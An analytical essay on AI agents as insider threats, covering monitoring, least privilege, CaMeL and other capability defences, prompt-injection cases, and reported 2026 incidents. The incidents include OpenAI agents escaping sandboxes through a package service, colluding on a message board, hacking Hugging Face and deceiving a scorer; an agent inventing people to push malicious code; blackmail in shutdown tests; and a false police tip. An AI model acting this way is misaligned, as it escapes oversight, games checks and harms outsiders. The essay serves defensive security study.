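Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, make the strongest case for treating models as insiders. They point out that AI models now run on the US military's classified networks, while most government rules on insiders still refer to "a person" or "personnel". A programme written for people may therefore overlook a model with the same access. They are right about this gap but go too far in calling the risk "functionally indistinguishable" from the human one, because vetting, deterrence and dismissal work differently on a model than on an employee, even if both could do the same damage.

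Vetting a model should be easier than vetting a person in several ways. A developer can copy a model, put the copies through a thousand staged temptations and then reset them, changing one detail at a time to see what makes the model misbehave. Realistic tests of people are much harder to arrange. At Y-12, guards received outstanding scores after managers told them up to three weeks ahead which buildings a mock attack would target.

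*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) is more pessimistic. It concludes that no test before release can detect an "agentic insider threat", which it defines as a model that passes its tests and misbehaves only after release. But this is true only because the definition excludes any model that fails a test, so it does not show that every model with a hidden aim would pass. The worry is still serious, because some models can recognise when they are being tested.

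Developers can also examine a model's internal workings, which Google DeepMind, according to Kahn, compares to using brain scans to read a person's thoughts. Nobody can yet use such methods to rule out a hidden aim, so a model that has one may pass the examination, as Ames passed his lie detector tests. If developers find a problem, they can retrain the model, but they then have to establish whether they have removed the aim or only the behaviour that revealed it.

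Agents are easier to monitor than employees in one respect, because a company can record everything an agent does and the agent has no private life to intrude on. But unusual behaviour can be harder to spot. Hanssen's thousands of searches would have looked strange to anyone who read the logs, while an agent may make thousands of searches on an ordinary day. Kahn reports that Google DeepMind's Rohin Shah considers AI "systematically different from humans", and gives agents' speed and scale as one of the differences. Another is that a single agent may do work from many different jobs, which makes it harder to define what the agent needs to know or what normal behaviour looks like.

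The supervisor must also understand the work, as the two-person rule for nuclear weapons requires. Hanssen was only one technically skilled employee, yet his colleagues could not always judge his computer work. Models can now prove theorems that mathematicians failed to prove for decades, so in some fields a company may have no employee who could recognise subtle sabotage.

Deterrence is the least certain part of the comparison. Hanssen had a salary, a family and a future to lose. A copy of a model may exist only for one task, and nobody knows whether it would regard retraining as a punishment. In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in simulated workplaces, including one where an executive planned to shut the model down. According to its report, reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), models sometimes resorted to blackmail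 or helped with corporate espionage when their goals required it.

These experiments leave open whether threats can deter a model. A threat deters only if good behaviour avoids the penalty, and a model already due to be shut down may have nothing to lose. Employers face the same problem with someone they are about to dismiss. The models tested are also old by now, and a simulation is weak evidence about real work. A scheming model with long-term aims might be easier to deter than a person, since exposure could deprive every copy of it of the chance to act. But it might behave well only until it found an opportunity worth the risk.

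That possibility weakens another premise of Google DeepMind's plan. Shah and Flynn propose giving agents more permissions as their behaviour earns trust, like a driving instructor who lets a student do more but keeps a second set of brakes. This makes sense for a learner who makes honest mistakes, because practice tends to reveal them. Good conduct is much weaker evidence of trustworthiness in an agent that is waiting for the right moment to misbehave.

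### One employee or a thousand copies

The biggest difference is in how many insiders are likely to be hostile at once. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees and each has a 0.1% chance of being hostile, independently of the others. There is then a 63% chance that at least one is hostile, but only about a 0.4% chance that five or more are. Insider programmes rely on most employees being loyal and able to report the few who are not. Bunn and Sagan complain that many nuclear sites prepare for only one hostile insider, although conspiracies made up about 10% of the crimes in one database.

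If the company replaces its staff with 1,000 copies of one model, and that model has a 0.1% chance of having a hostile aim in its weights, the expected number of hostile workers is still one. But there is a 99.9% chance that none of the copies is hostile and a 0.1% chance that all of them are. If all of them are, no loyal colleague is left to raise the alarm. A reviewer that runs on the same model would be hostile too, and a reviewer model from another company may still make correlated errors. Dawn Song, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Axios that the whole system of oversight breaks down if a monitoring model protects its peer.

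For copies of one model, the relevant base rate is therefore how often the model acts on a hostile aim, if it has one. Suppose a hostile model does so in one task in 1,000, and the monitor is as accurate as before. Over a million tasks, the monitor will flag 990 of the 1,000 hostile acts and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless tasks, 10,980 in all. A harmless model would produce about 10,000 alarms. The difference is too large to be chance, but the company can use it only if it knows the false-positive rate very precisely. If the true rate were 1.1% instead of 1%, a harmless model would produce about 11,000 alarms.

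Investigating the alarms might settle the matter, although counting them will not. As with the employees, about 9% of the alarms from the hostile model are correct. If investigators examined 50 of them at random, they would have about a 99% chance of finding at least one hostile act, provided they could recognise it. One proven hostile act by a model is evidence about every copy, whereas an employer who identifies one spy among 1,000 employees learns little about the other 999. The FBI, for example, arrested Ames seven years before Hanssen, although both had betrayed the same two KGB officers.

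It is hard to prove that a model is hostile, because a hostile act can look like the misinterpretation or overeagerness that Google DeepMind usually found. The act might also have a cause outside the weights, such as a malicious instruction on a web page that only one copy had read. Unlike with Hanssen, investigators can put fresh copies in the same situation hundreds of times, with and without the web page, or with clearer instructions. If the copies misbehave only when the page is present, the page is probably the cause. If they still misbehave after every innocent explanation has been removed, the company has a strong reason to suspect the model itself.

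The company can then switch off every copy at once, but this may be harder than it sounds. The FBI would have lost only one mediocre manager by dismissing Hanssen, yet his superiors still found it easier to move him to a job where they largely forgot about him. A company that withdraws its main AI model may lose most of its programming capacity in an afternoon, so its managers will have a strong incentive to accept an explanation like Hanssen's about the colour printer.

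## Least privilege and mediation for AI agents, 2025–2026

A company that cannot withdraw its main AI model needs limits that hold while the model keeps working. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a position paper published in May 2026 and later revised, argues for building those limits outside the model. The paper accepts that training a model to resist manipulation helps, but persistent attackers have kept finding inputs that defeat the training. Rules outside the model are also safer to tighten, because if they are enforced correctly, removing one permission never restores another that the company removed earlier, whereas retraining a model cannot guarantee this.

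The paper relies on five principles. Least privilege and complete mediation come from the 1975 list. Tamper resistance protects the trusted computing base from unauthorised changes. Secure information flow governs where data may go after the agent has legitimately read it. Under the last principle, the "human weak link", designers should account for users who approve requests they do not understand, administrators who write loose policies and programmers who make mistakes in the reference monitor.

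### Eleven attacks by outsiders

To test the principles, the paper examines eleven attacks on agents and marks which principles each one violated.

| Principle | Attacks | Targets |
|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | 11 | All of them |
| Least privilege | 6 | Microsoft Copilot, Devin (twice), Cursor, Claude Code, computer-use agents |
| Complete mediation | 3 | Microsoft Copilot, DeepSeek, command-line tools |
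| Tamper resistance | 2 | ChatGPT's memory, Amp |
| Human weak link | 2 | ChatGPT Operator, computer-use agents |

Devin, a coding agent, had a tool for making a test server visible on the internet. A malicious web page got Devin to publish its whole file system with that tool, which a limit on the tool would have prevented. Amp, another coding agent, could edit the settings file that listed the commands it was allowed to run without asking, so an attacker's instruction could widen its permissions. Microsoft's Copilot read a hostile message, searched the user's private data and hid what it found in a link for the user to click. There were good reasons to let Copilot read emails and write links, but the harm came from letting private data pass into the links.

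The counts are rough. For example, the paper's discussion also links the attack on ChatGPT's memory to least privilege, and the attack on Cursor to complete mediation and tamper resistance. Ten of the eleven cases come from one security researcher, Johann Rehberger, who co-wrote an earlier version of the paper. The table therefore shows which kinds of failure he found, but is weak evidence of how common each kind is.

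In all eleven cases, an outsider planted text for the model to read, and the model followed it. Nothing suggests that the models had aims of their own. The paper recommends separating instructions from data, sandboxing agents with the fewest possible permissions, and controlling information flow. Separating instructions from data stops an agent from following instructions on a web page, but it doesn't stop an agent from acting on its own aims. A sandbox without internet access protects against both.

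Many products do not yet apply the principles. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, examined four OpenClaw-type assistants, which run on a user's computer and can access files, email and other accounts. All four put trusted and untrusted text into the same context and enforced file permissions at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming text. OpenClaw had more than 100 catalogued vulnerabilities within months of its release in November 2025. Pirch and colleagues think well-known operating-system techniques would fix many such problems, so these failures are weak evidence against the techniques.

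### Rules for a job that nobody has described

Applying the principles properly is still harder than it was for operating systems. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* gives the example of a browser agent asked to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent only needs permission to open that issue and write in the comment box, but nobody could have known this before the user typed the request. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the system has to work out new permissions when the agent's context may already contain a stranger's text. Clearing the context is safe, but it makes the agent lose what it has learned.

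The request is also in ordinary language, which a reference monitor cannot enforce. Some person or program has to translate it. Let N stand for what the user and the company asked for, and P for the formal policy. The translation is correct if, for every action a and every state s that the system can reach,

N allows a in s if and only if P allows a in s.

The payroll company might tell its agent to fix the overtime calculation without touching "anything sensitive". If the test data combines real names with invented salaries, the instruction leaves unclear whether that data is sensitive. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concludes that any automatic check of whether N and P agree can only be probabilistic. It lists three open problems: determining what such words refer to, making the check more reliable, and limiting the disagreement that remains. Better enforcement does not help with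 any of them. *AGENTCAP* (2026), which describes a system that issues signed permits to agents, warns that its review tools "cannot compensate for an incorrectly trusted source or an over-permissive policy".

Even a precise policy needs a point at which software can apply it. An operating system can see that a program wants to open a particular file. An agent that works through the screen sends commands such as click(x, y). Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues point out in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) that the same click could log in, delete data or open a malicious site, depending on what is under the pointer. Designers can check the messages a browser sends to a website, because those messages name the operation, but desktop programs often send no such messages.

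A second language model could interpret the screen or the policy, but it would make mistakes of its own. If it blocks 99% of forbidden actions and its mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is

1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which is 63% for 100 attempts and 95% for 300. An outsider can plant text on hundreds of web pages at little cost and keep the wording that works. A scheming model has more to lose, since each blocked attempt may expose it. A fallible monitor is therefore probably worth more against a scheming model than against an anonymous attacker, as long as somebody investigates what it blocks.

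Information-flow control doesn't rely on a model's judgement. Like the military rules of the 1970s, it attaches a label to each piece of data. If z is derived from x and y, its label is

λ(z) = λ(x) ⊔ λ(y),

where ⊔ gives the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. A language model mixes everything in its context, so the system has to assume that every output depends on every input. Once the payroll agent has read a single confidential salary record, everything it writes afterwards counts as confidential, including its requests for packages.

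In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated how far the arrangement of agents can slow this spread. They gave teams of agents tasks with 20 linked tool calls, marked some calls as sensitive and counted how many ended up with the sensitive label. Labels spread least in teams whose members could all communicate directly. With four sensitive calls, routing everything through a central agent raised the share of labelled calls by about five percentage points. Labels also spread less in larger teams, but a fully connected team of 20 has 190 links to monitor, compared with 10 for a team of five. Giving all the sensitive calls to a few agents also reduced the spread. No arrangement stopped it, so someone the company trusts sometimes has to lower a label deliberately.

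### A compiler with two masters

Several of the eleven attacks resemble an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time, which Hardy recalled in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Customers who ran Tymshare's compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write to a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The same directory held the billing records. When one customer named the billing file for the debugging output, the compiler overwrote it.

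The customer had no right to change that file, but the compiler did. It had authority from both the customer and Tymshare, but no way to specify to the operating system which one to use. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two authorities. When Hardy last wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen ANDs and ORs.

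Norm Hardy preferred capabilities, the mechanism in Schroeder's 1972 design, because a capability both identifies a file and carries the right to use it. Tymshare would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would give it another for the debugging output. A customer without a capability for the billing file could not pass one on, and typing the file's name would not give access to it.

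*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (2026) identifies four sources of instructions for an AI agent: the user's request, descriptions of workflows, descriptions of tools, and the results of earlier steps. All of them reach the model as text in one context, so any of them can influence which tool the agent uses or where it sends a file. The paper proposes rules about which source may determine which part of an action. For the payroll agent, the rules might let only the user's request determine which program to change, but let a package's documentation supply a version number.

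Hardy's compiler misused its authority by accident, and capabilities fixed this by letting it specify which authority to use. Capabilities would also keep a deliberately hostile compiler out of the billing file, but it could still write false numbers to the statistics file.

### How CaMeL works and what it costs

In 2025 Google DeepMind published CaMeL, a design that uses capabilities to stop untrusted data from directing an agent. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) illustrates the design with a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder.

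1. A privileged model, which sees only the user's request, writes a short program: fetch the email, extract Bob's address, send the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one step at a time.
3. When the program needs something from the email, a quarantined model reads it and returns the address. This model has no tools, and the privileged model never sees its answer.
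4. The interpreter records that the address came from an email and is therefore untrusted. Before sending anything, it checks the policy, which may require a known recipient or the user's approval.

Willison, a software developer, had proposed the two models in 2023, without the interpreter's tracking. In his version, a malicious email could not add a step to the program, but it could supply the attacker's address instead of Bob's. CaMeL gives each value tags, called capabilities, that record where it came from and who may read it, so the interpreter can catch the substitution.

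The protection makes agents less useful. AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, gives agents office, banking, travel and messaging tasks and plants malicious instructions in what they read. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, cite an early result in which CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks. In *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing design, an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw and another system, Progent, completed 59 each. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on the banking tasks with GPT-5.2. It completed 67% with the policy checks off and 37.5% with them on, which suggests that the checks cause much of the loss, though the margins of error are wide because there were only 16 tasks. CaMeL also needs more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that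 the median task took 2.8 times as much input text and 2.7 times as much output.

These comparisons may be unfair to CaMeL. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, point out that the undefended agents in such tests act freely, while real products ask people to approve risky actions. Information-flow control can show that some of those actions are safe, so no one has to approve them. In their tests, a basic version reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of tasks completed. Planning around the policy reduced approvals further. For example, if an email lists ten tasks, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions.

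CaMeL works best when the planner can foresee the steps. Foerster and colleagues adapted it to agents that control a screen, where the planner has to prepare for pop-ups, missing buttons and failed clicks without seeing any of them. The plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with four on AgentDojo, and the agents kept at most 57% of the performance that frontier models had without the protection. An attacker could still use a fake button to steer an agent into the wrong branch. Debugging would probably be hard to plan too, because each step depends on the last error message.

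The guarantee also covers only one agent at a time. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three CaMeL agents, one to coordinate, one to search a database and one to send messages. A malicious instruction in the database reached the coordinator as untrusted data and did no harm there. But the coordinator included the data in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed job applicants' details to an outsider. Each agent had followed its own rules, but the system as a whole was a confused deputy. Peters-Gill and colleagues then separated the channels that carried instructions and data between agents. In their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with separately protected agents and never with the separate channels. The change made the agents less useful, though stronger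 models lost less.

### If the planner is the adversary

CaMeL assumes that the privileged model is honest. Kolluri and colleagues also trust the planner's model, along with the user and the tools, and distrust only the data. But a planner with a hidden aim can write a harmful step into the program itself, without being prompted by a malicious email.

The interpreter will still check that step, so some of the protection remains. How much depends on the rule. Kolluri and colleagues describe one rule that permits an action if no untrusted data influenced the decision to take it. A hostile planner passes easily, because the system counts its plan as trusted. Another rule permits data d to go to a set of recipients R only if

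R ⊆ readers(d),

meaning that every recipient already has the right to read it. If Ann, Ben and Carol may read one document, and Ben, Carol and Dan another, then a summary of both may go only to Ben and Carol. This rule holds whether or not the planner is honest. For outgoing messages, however, Kolluri and colleagues accept an action that satisfies either rule. That is reasonable against outsiders, but a company that distrusts its planner would have to insist on the rule about readers.

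Garby and colleagues built an agent whose planner may declare a piece of untrusted data acceptable, and they proved in Lean that such exceptions cannot weaken the rules on secrecy. The planner decides on its exceptions before it sees any outside data, so an attacker cannot influence them, but a hostile planner could grant itself any exception it wanted. Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's tracking that would let a program leak secrets if it were written to exploit them, which only a hostile planner would have reason to do.

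In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) assume that the model may be fully cooperating with an attacker. Their agent must write its actions as programs in a restricted form of Scala, and the compiler rejects any program that could leak secret data. The data comes in a sealed wrapper. A program can process the contents only with functions that cannot write files or use the network, and the result stays sealed. The user can read the result, but the model sees only asterisks.

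With the wrapper, no secrets reached the agent's output in 131 trials with each of two models. Eleven of the trials were direct or disguised requests for secrets, and without the wrapper one of the models, MiniMax M2.5, revealed them in eight. The restrictions only slightly reduced the share of a set of programming problems that MiniMax M2.5 solved, from 43.3% to 41.7%. The trials did not include a model pursuing its own plan, but the compiler applies the same check whoever writes the program. *Bounded Agents* (2026) comes closer to testing a hostile model, because it inserts the attacker's tool calls directly instead of trying to trick the model into making them. However, those calls came from a fixed list, and a capable adversary would choose its own.

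Odersky and colleagues exclude three things from their guarantee. The compiler cannot check outside programs that the agent starts, so protection there depends entirely on the list of permitted commands. The guarantee also doesn't cover the small amount of information a program might leak through timing, a problem Lampson had identified decades earlier, or whether the program's answer is correct.

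### The payroll agent, permission by permission

The payroll agent has four permissions. The table shows what strict limits on each would achieve, assuming that the enforcement works.

| Permission | Limit | Harm prevented | Harm remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the code | Payroll program only, no passwords or salary data | Copying salaries, bank details or keys | Learning the program's weak points |
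| Run tests | Invented employees, no network, a fresh machine each time | Changing live pay, leaving messages for later runs | Attacking the sandbox |
| Fetch packages | Read-only internal store that staff fill | Contacting outside servers, hiding data in requests | Choosing a package with a known flaw |
| Propose changes | Payroll files only, no edits to permissions, no right to approve | Putting its own change live, widening its access | Proposing a change that pays people wrongly |

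Under the first three limits, even a hostile agent would have no salary data to steal and no outside server to send data to. The main drawback for the company is delay, because a package that nobody anticipated has to wait until someone adds it to the store.

The last permission, to propose edits, is different. Suppose the company pays 20,000 people every two weeks, and the agent proposes an edit that takes five cents from each payment and sends the money to one account. The edit would collect $0.05 × 20,000 × 26 = $26,000 a year, and each employee would lose $1.30. The agent doesn't need to see a salary, use the network or touch the live system, because the company's release system deploys the edit. The release system is in the position of Hardy's compiler because it acts for the agent with an authority the agent lacks.

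No tighter permission would solve this. A reference monitor sees an action a only through some description D(a), such as the account, the file and the type of operation, and it permits the action if that description is on its list. If an honest edit h and a dishonest edit m have the same description,

D(h) = D(m),

then every list that permits h also permits m. Least privilege can remove the harmful actions whose descriptions no honest task shares. What remains is harm within granted authority. To reduce it, the company needs a description that distinguishes h from m, and for payroll that means knowing what people should be paid.

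AgentDojo's banking tasks include a close parallel. A user asks the agent to read a file and make the payment it describes, and the attacker replaces the file with a different payment request. Only two of 1,296 attacks on Garby and colleagues' agent succeeded, and both were of this kind. The CaMeL paper had already identified this case and placed it outside its threat model. Forbidding payments based on a file's contents blocks the attack, but it also prevents the agent from paying the legitimate bill. When Garby and colleagues stopped the planner from making exceptions, one model's completed tasks fell from 36 of 48 to 30.

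### Review, narrower jobs and undoing mistakes

The company can review what the agent produces. The monitor would get a better description of an edit from a comparison of the wages the old and new programs would pay, which a second reviewer might make, than from the name of the edited file. Odersky and colleagues' wrapper could let the agent run this comparison on real salaries without seeing them, and show the results only to a payroll clerk. But payroll is a favourable case because people can work out the right answer separately, which is harder for a software design or a research plan. Review also makes security depend on reviewers, who may share the agent's mistakes or approve changes out of habit.

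Narrowing the agent's job would leave less to review. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* lists seven ways to make an agent less flexible, such as fixing its sequence of steps, limiting its tools or removing its memory. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, recommends a paper whose designs deliberately stop agents from solving arbitrary tasks. The payroll company could let its agent edit only a table of overtime rates, while a fixed program does the arithmetic. The agent could no longer divert money to an account, but it could still enter a rate of 1.4 where the law requires 1.5. Someone who earns $20 an hour and works 100 hours of overtime a year would then lose 0.1 × 20 × 100 = $200 a year, far more than the diversion would have cost them. Narrowing still helps, because a single wrong rate is much easier to spot than a few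 altered lines of code, but the agent could no longer do most of the work the company wanted it for.

Reversible actions seem to need less protection. Tallam and Miller suggest letting agents read open data after a basic check, asking for a quick confirmation before changes to the user's own files, and keeping the strictest checks for irreversible actions such as payments. Code is easy to restore, but wages are harder because money that has left the company may be gone, and an underpaid employee may already have missed the rent. Someone also has to notice the problem before anyone can reverse it, and the diversion costs another $1,000 for each pay period it stays hidden. A one-day delay before each payment, which Saltzer and Schroeder's "prescript" would allow, is useful only if someone checks the figures in that time.

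The company could also accept a less useful agent. In *The Same Zero* (2026), a filter that restricted which tools an agent could use stopped every attack on AgentDojo, but the agent completed only 25.0% of its tasks, down from 86.6% without a defence. A milder defence let 0.5% of attacks through and completed 79.7%. If every task came with an attack, the filter would be the better choice only where a successful attack cost more than

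(0.797 − 0.250) / 0.005 ≈ 109

times the value of a completed task. If one task in 1,000 came with an attack, the figure would be about 109,000. For an agent that can make large payments, that may be a reasonable trade. A stricter filter would still do little about the dishonest overtime edit.

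## The containment failures of 2026 and the dispute over them

The limits on the payroll agent are useful only if the company can enforce them. One limit requires the agent to fetch software packages from an internal store instead of the internet. In 2026 OpenAI used a similar arrangement while testing its models, but its agents escaped through the package service and then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

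### How the agents got out

The tests included ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the setup. Each agent had its own sandbox, which OpenAI meant to isolate from the internet and from the other agents. To measure the models' full abilities, the company ran them without some of the safeguards its public products have. The agents still needed software packages, so they all had access to one internal package service that could download from the internet.

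| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note on the package service asking other agents for a file |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the service; around this time an internal team notices forbidden internet access and activity on the agents' message board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff decide that the evaluation can continue |
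| 4–5 July | Heavy traffic from agents knocks out the service; OpenAI opens a security incident |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| 8 July | Agents get back onto the internet and set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring detects suspicious activity on its own systems |
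| 20–21 July | OpenAI links the two events and discloses its part |

OpenAI's technical report also lists a file that agents wrote to the service on 20 April, but the May note was the first message from one agent to others. In July the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, they could read 956 stored secrets there. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

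OpenAI did not know that its own agents were responsible for the intrusion when Hugging Face disclosed it. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI invited outside researchers from Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to study the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimated that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the July message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

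### Tasks that nobody had solved

OpenAI found that the agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible. Before the incident, none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up there as a task that some model had solved. The agents were also more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them reason.

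Training had probably encouraged this. During one training run that contributed to the main model involved, agents increasingly probed their surroundings when a tool was missing or broken. Some earned a reward for it, which made them more likely to try it again.

In two of the earliest cases, the boundary made the task impossible. On 8 May an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on the internet, which it could not reach. It tried and failed to make the package service fetch them. The agent that left the note on 12 May also needed a file it had no way to download. Least privilege depends on someone knowing which permissions a job needs, and here the permissions did not fit the job. When a limit rules out honest success, a persistent agent has a reason to attack it. OpenAI had not intended the mismatch, and it describes such mistakes as hard to eliminate in training on this scale.

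### Which principles failed

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* identifies three violations:

- Complete mediation: OpenAI restricted the agents' direct connections, but the package service could send unauthorised requests to the internet on their behalf.
- Secure information flow: agents in separate sandboxes could change what the service stored, and so pass messages to one another.
- Least privilege: agents could use access meant for fetching packages to reach any address on the internet.

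The package service was a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler.

Least common mechanism is not among the paper's five principles, but it describes the danger most directly. Saltzer and Schroeder warned in 1975 that whatever users share can carry information between them. Stricter permissions would not have removed this danger, because Wijk and colleagues found that agents could communicate using only the permissions they needed to install packages. When 1,200 agents share one service, it connects

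1,200 × 1,199 / 2 = 719,400

pairs of agents. If each agent has its own copy of the packages, the service connects none. Separate copies would probably cost little compared with running the models. They would also have to come from staff or from a separate system, because a private copy that could download from the internet would still be a way out.

OpenAI's repair in early July is the best evidence that the design was at fault, and not just the individual flaws. The company blocked the flaws it had found, removed the agents' access to some functions and rebuilt the service, but the agents still shared it. Within about a day of the evaluations resuming, they had found another flaw and regained internet access. OpenAI had defended against the attacks it knew about, but the 1975 principles exist because designers can't anticipate every attack.

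The comparison is confounded because the main model had trained while the first message board existed. Its agents may have learned to look for such a service, whereas an agent new to the sandbox might never have looked for one.

The design principles do not cover how a company should respond to an alarm. The staff who investigated the June alert had worked out that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route through the network. They let the evaluation continue, and the attack on Hugging Face began two weeks later. The leaders responsible for incident response did not learn how significant the message board was. Matthew Green, a cryptography professor judging from outside the company, infers in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026) that no security team at OpenAI had clear authority to overrule the researchers running the experiments. OpenAI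 has acknowledged that it needed clearer rules on who could stop a run.

### Scheming, or chasing a score?

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than to steal the answers. Within hours of setting up the July message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the expected answer to any ExploitGym task, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

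Fortune (2026) reported that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's investigation, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Carreira's description may be fair, but Fortune's is hard to reconcile with the agents' written reasoning. One agent noted that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Another decided against doing unauthorised harm, then changed its mind when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others called the attack unethical and left.

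The agents deceived or tried to deceive, as a scheming model would, but their target was the scorer. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, while OpenAI found little evidence that agents tried to mislead human reviewers. Some agents drifted from their own tasks and collected access that might be useful to the group, which is closer to what people fear from a scheming model. Overall, though, chasing a score explains the evidence better than a hidden long-term aim does.

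A sandbox with no route to the internet would have stopped the attack whatever the agents wanted, but detection depends on their motives. This misbehaviour was easy to notice, because the agents overloaded a service until it failed and wrote about their plans in plain language. OpenAI still needed almost ten weeks from the first note to understand what was happening. An agent that was hiding from people would probably have sent less traffic.

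The incident also suggests that a thousand copies of a model may not act as identical insiders. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports that 95% of the agents in the attack ran the same internal model, and that about 90% of those active on the message board when the attack began took part. The failures were strongly correlated, as one would expect from copies. But some agents refused, and at least some of those were probably copies of the same model. An agent's behavior seems to have depended on what it had read or been told as well as on its weights. That makes a shared message board more dangerous, because it can lead copies to act together when they would have behaved differently alone.

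### Harm without a breakout

In late July, agents also misbehaved at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), although they broke no boundary. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve cybersecurity challenges in simulated networks. AISI had given the models internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total on the real internet.

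Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21%. That figure is a poor guide to how the model behaves elsewhere because, as AISI explains, most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, and agents found and reused what others had left behind.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. A maintainer had to approve the change, so the agent invented several people to press for approval. Separation of privilege is supposed to prevent this kind of harm, and the agent attacked it by making one party look like several. The attempt failed because a human maintainer became suspicious and refused. AISI found no real-world harm but described the margin as narrow in several cases.

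AISI's policy allowed internet access, and the agents used it to contact strangers. Because this harm fell within the agents' granted authority, even a perfect reference monitor enforcing the policy as written would not have prevented it. AISI would have needed a narrower policy, such as access only to the sites that supplied the tools, or a second party to judge what the agents sent.

Impossible tasks again explain only part of the behaviour. In some runs, faulty instructions led agents to believe that they could not succeed without going beyond the task, but in others agents went beyond it even when they had everything they needed. AISI was unsure when the main agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

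In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026) calls this "genie behavior", a term he had already been using for AI systems that pursue a request in ways nobody sanctioned. Newer models still behave this way. In September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than the company's earlier models, though only in simulations.

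Some agents at Anthropic faced no boundary. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes tests in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access. An outside partner had built the tests, and a configuration error left them online. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website. The false statement made matters worse, because an agent that believes it is in a simulation has less reason to hold back.

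In October, Anthropic disclosed a more varied set of cases from its evaluations and everyday internal use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four groups:

- Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee.
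- It got around limits in the tool it used to fetch web pages.

IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that in one case Claude Haiku 4.5 told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide. Anthropic considered the impact of all the cases minimal and far less serious than that of the attacks it had disclosed earlier.

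Only the last group clearly involved a limit on Claude's own tools, and checking every request more completely might have prevented it. In the other groups, Claude mostly misused systems that belonged to someone else. A sandbox built to protect Anthropic's files and weights isn't designed to stop a false tip to the police. A company that also wants to protect outsiders has to write that into its policy and then decide which forms an agent may submit.

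### The case against ordinary sandboxes

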